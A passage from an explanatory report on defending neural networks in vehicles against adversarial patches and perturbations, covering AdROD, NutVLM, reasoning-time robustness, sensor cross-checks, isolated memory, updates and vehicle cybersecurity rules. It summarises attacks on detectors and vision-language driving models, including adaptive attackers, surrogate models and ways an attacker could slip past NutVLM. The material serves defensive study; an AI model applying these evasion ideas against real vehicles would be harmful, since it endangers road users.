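The team also tested attackers who know how AdROD works but not the random numbers it will draw. The strongest attacker had a copy of the hypernetwork and used it to generate detectors to practice on. This raised the attack's success rate against the always-on version from 19.5% to only 25.7%. When the attacker practiced on ten detectors at once instead of two, the patch worked less well, even on the undefended detector. This suggests that the search did not find the most effective patch, so a longer or better search might do more damage.

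In a driving simulator, the car approached an attacked stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h, with the detector running at 20 frames per second. Both versions always stopped at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the on-demand version occasionally missed the sign because the car had too few frames to start tracking it. Slowing the detector to 5–10 frames per second, closer to the Jetson's rate under attack, made these misses more common. The always-on version never missed a stop, even at those rates.

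AdROD looks like the most practical defence here for a car's object detector, at least at city speeds. But it does not protect against fake objects, and faking a sign is easier than hiding one if the car keeps detected signs in memory.

### NutVLM: a defence for models that answer in text

*NutVLM* protects vision-language driving models by checking each image before it reaches the model. A small network reconstructs the image block by block, and large errors suggest something unusual. If the errors are concentrated in one place, the system treats that area as a patch and covers it with gray. If they are spread across the image, it treats the whole image as tampered with.

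Covering a whole picture would hide the road, so in that case NutVLM changes the text instruction instead. A separate image-and-text model, CLIP, measures how well the instruction matches the image. NutVLM adjusts the instruction in three gradient steps to improve the match and adds the nearest available tokens to the end. The added text does not read as advice; one example contains "pleasedel", "remncar" and three exclamation marks.

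NutVLM's gains are small. On questions about driving videos, it raised the Dolphins model's average score from 40.86 to 41.74 out of 100 under the strongest whole-image attack. It raised the score more on videos without an attack, from 45.03 to 46.83, so some of the benefit probably comes from better prompts rather than from resisting the attack. Covering patches worked better, raising the average score from 52.48 to 56.31. The detector correctly sorted 72% of the driving images into clean, patched and fully altered.

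The system processes 0.44 images per second on a server with a high-end graphics card, or one every 2.3 seconds. The driving model accounts for most of that time, since the system ran at 0.46 images per second without the prompt correction. None of the tests used an attack designed to get past NutVLM, and none measured driving performance. An attacker who knew the defence could try to keep the reconstruction errors low, or make a harmless part of the scene look like a patch so that NutVLM covers it.

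### Giving a model more time to reason

A model that reasons in text can use more computation on a difficult input by writing more before it answers. OpenAI researchers reported in early 2025 that longer reasoning made language models much more resistant to many text attacks. It helped less with images. On a set of adversarial photographs, the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39%.

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can already make some sense of the altered image. They compared three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model: one with no adversarial training, one with an image encoder adapted with a budget of 2/255, and one with adversarial training throughout at 8/255.

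Each model classified 200 photographs that an attacker had used surrogate models to alter by up to 16/255. The table shows each model's percent accuracy when it answered immediately and when it could write up to 500 tokens first.

| Adversarial training | Clean, at once | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, at once | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
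| Image encoder only | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Throughout | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

Reasoning added 6.5 points on attacked images for the ordinary model and 9.5 to 11 for the others, a gap of only six to nine of the 200 images. Two ordinary models with 72 and 90 billion parameters, which had to choose from a longer list of labels, gained 5 and 0.5 points, so a larger model did not make up for the missing adversarial training.

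The team also ran white-box attacks, in which PGD used the gradients of the whole model, including its instructions. They added computation by repeating a sentence in the prompt up to five times. With a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, this raised the steps needed to fool the most robust model from 25 to 63, but only from 6 to 7 for the ordinary model.

This supports the hypothesis, but an attacker with a computer could run 63 steps without much difficulty. The repeated sentence also described the object correctly, and the model had a separate instruction to trust that text if the image conflicted with it, whereas a car has no such description of the road ahead.

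Long reasoning would be too slow for driving. A 10-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights needs about 18 ms per token on a Jetson T4000, so 500 tokens would take about 9 seconds. Making the image encoder robust during training is more useful to a carmaker. It brought most of the benefit, raising accuracy on attacked images from 38% to 56% before the model did any reasoning.

### Checks across time and sensors

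A device can also compare a network's current output with its output a moment earlier. AdROD's on-demand version does this to check whether a stop sign has vanished too suddenly. The check adds only about 3% to the time per frame, but it works only if the detector has already detected the object at least once, so a patch that hides the sign from the start never triggers it. Attackers can also design patterns that look consistent. The FlyTrap umbrellas, for example, produced boxes with human proportions.

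Comparing different sensors is harder to evade, because a printed pattern that misleads a camera may not affect lidar or radar. If a stereo camera places a stopped truck 35 meters away and lidar places it at 15, the car can detect that at least one is wrong, but it still has to decide which to use. Using the shorter distance protects it from a pattern that makes the truck look farther away, though one that makes the truck look closer can still cause needless braking.

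Some information also comes from only one sensor. Lidar can confirm that a flat panel stands beside the road, but it usually cannot read the speed limit printed on it. And when a single network combines the sensors, an attack on one can corrupt the result, as happened to TransFuser when an attacker altered only its camera image. Processing each sensor's data separately and then comparing the results avoids that problem, but the extra sensors add to the cost and power use of every unit. Some manufacturers leave them out, and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite Tesla, whose driving systems use cameras instead of lidar and radar.

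### Keeping the weights in isolated memory

Many phone and vehicle processors have a protected area whose memory the main operating system cannot read. An app can store its neural network encrypted and decrypt it only inside this area. Someone who searches the phone's ordinary memory, as Sun and colleagues did, would then find nothing useful.

The protected area is usually small and may not have access to the graphics processor or neural accelerator, so running a whole network there can be slow. Developers can instead put only the most sensitive layers inside, but the layers outside remain readable.

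Isolation also doesn't make the network itself more robust. The device still has to answer queries, and Huckelberry and colleagues built a working surrogate from the answers to only 50,000 of them. If the network started from a public model, the attacker may not need even those answers. Isolation therefore protects a company's investment in its weights better than it stops adversarial examples, although it makes the attacker's work slower and less precise.

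### Updating a network after release

When a new attack gets past the defences, the manufacturer can replace the network. Engineers first retrain the network and compress it again, then repeat the tests, since retraining and compression can both change its robustness. The manufacturer then signs the new file with a secret key and sends it to the devices over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection.

A well-designed device checks the file's signature to confirm that the file came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it. It writes the file to a spare area of storage and switches to the new version at the next restart. If the new version fails to start, the device goes back to the old one.

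Small updates download much faster than whole models. A 10-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter is 5 gigabytes and would take about 33 minutes to download at 20 megabits per second. A small correction such as the Recti-Q adapter, at 0.34 megabytes, would take a fraction of a second.

Updates also give attackers a new target. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which sets cybersecurity rules for vehicles, lists threats such as forged firmware, stolen signing keys and attacks that block the update server. It also lists replay attacks that return a component to older software, which would undo any fix the manufacturer had made to a network.

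Replacing the network may not remove the weakness, either, as JackZebra's success against several versions of TCP suggests.

Many microcontrollers never receive an update. A sensor without a radio needs someone to connect a cable, which is rarely practical once thousands of them are inside walls or machines. If a chip has 1 megabyte of permanent storage and its program and network fill 600 kilobytes, it has no room for a second copy, so an update would have to overwrite the old version. A power failure halfway through could then leave the chip unable to start. On a battery-powered sensor, receiving and writing the file also uses energy meant to last for years. And a company that sells a sensor for a few dollars has little reason to keep retraining its network. The manufacturer therefore has to build any defence into these devices before selling them.

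### What the rules ask of carmakers

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply when they approve new models. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind these rules. UNECE's Regulation 155 covers cars, trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit, so it does not apply to phones or drones.

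Under Regulation 155, a carmaker must run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after production ends, until no vehicle of that type is still in use. An approval authority certifies the system for up to three years at a time. For each type of vehicle, the carmaker must assess the risks, protect against them and test the protections before approval.

After the sale, the carmaker must continually monitor its vehicles for attacks and vulnerabilities, and report to the authority at least once a year. It must also deal "within a reasonable timeframe" with threats that need a response, but the regulation does not define that timeframe. If the carmaker's reports or responses are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate.

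The regulation does not clearly cover adversarial patches. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and most of its listed threats involve messages, software, keys or physical connections. One entry mentions interference with sensors, but a sticker on a stop sign changes only what the camera sees and leaves the car's electronics untouched. The carmaker must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could reasonably expect it to assess patches. The regulation does not specify how robust a network has to be.

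UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which took effect in January 2021, provides for the approval of both the vehicle and the carmaker's system for managing software updates. It applies to vehicles that permit software updates, so it does not by itself require carmakers to make vehicles updatable. The testing company UL explains that carmakers assign an identification number to the software that matters for approval, such as the steering software, and that inspectors can read this number from the vehicle.

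A carmaker may also have to report a retrained network to the approval authority. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to report any change to a vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity performance. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or require further tests, which could delay an urgent fix.

Neither regulation deals specifically with neural networks. ISO's specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) comes closer. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles, and it addresses the risk that a wrong or inadequate output makes the vehicle behave dangerously. It describes how a carmaker can document an argument that the remaining risk is reasonable.

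According to ISO, the specification's chapter on vehicles already in use covers collecting data from the field, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying the network. The document is a technical specification, not a law, and it focuses on machine learning in general rather than the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

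All these arrangements assume the carmaker still exists. In a May 2026 paper for a UN working group, Germany asked what happens to a vehicle's safety when its manufacturer closes and can no longer carry out its post-sale duties (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).
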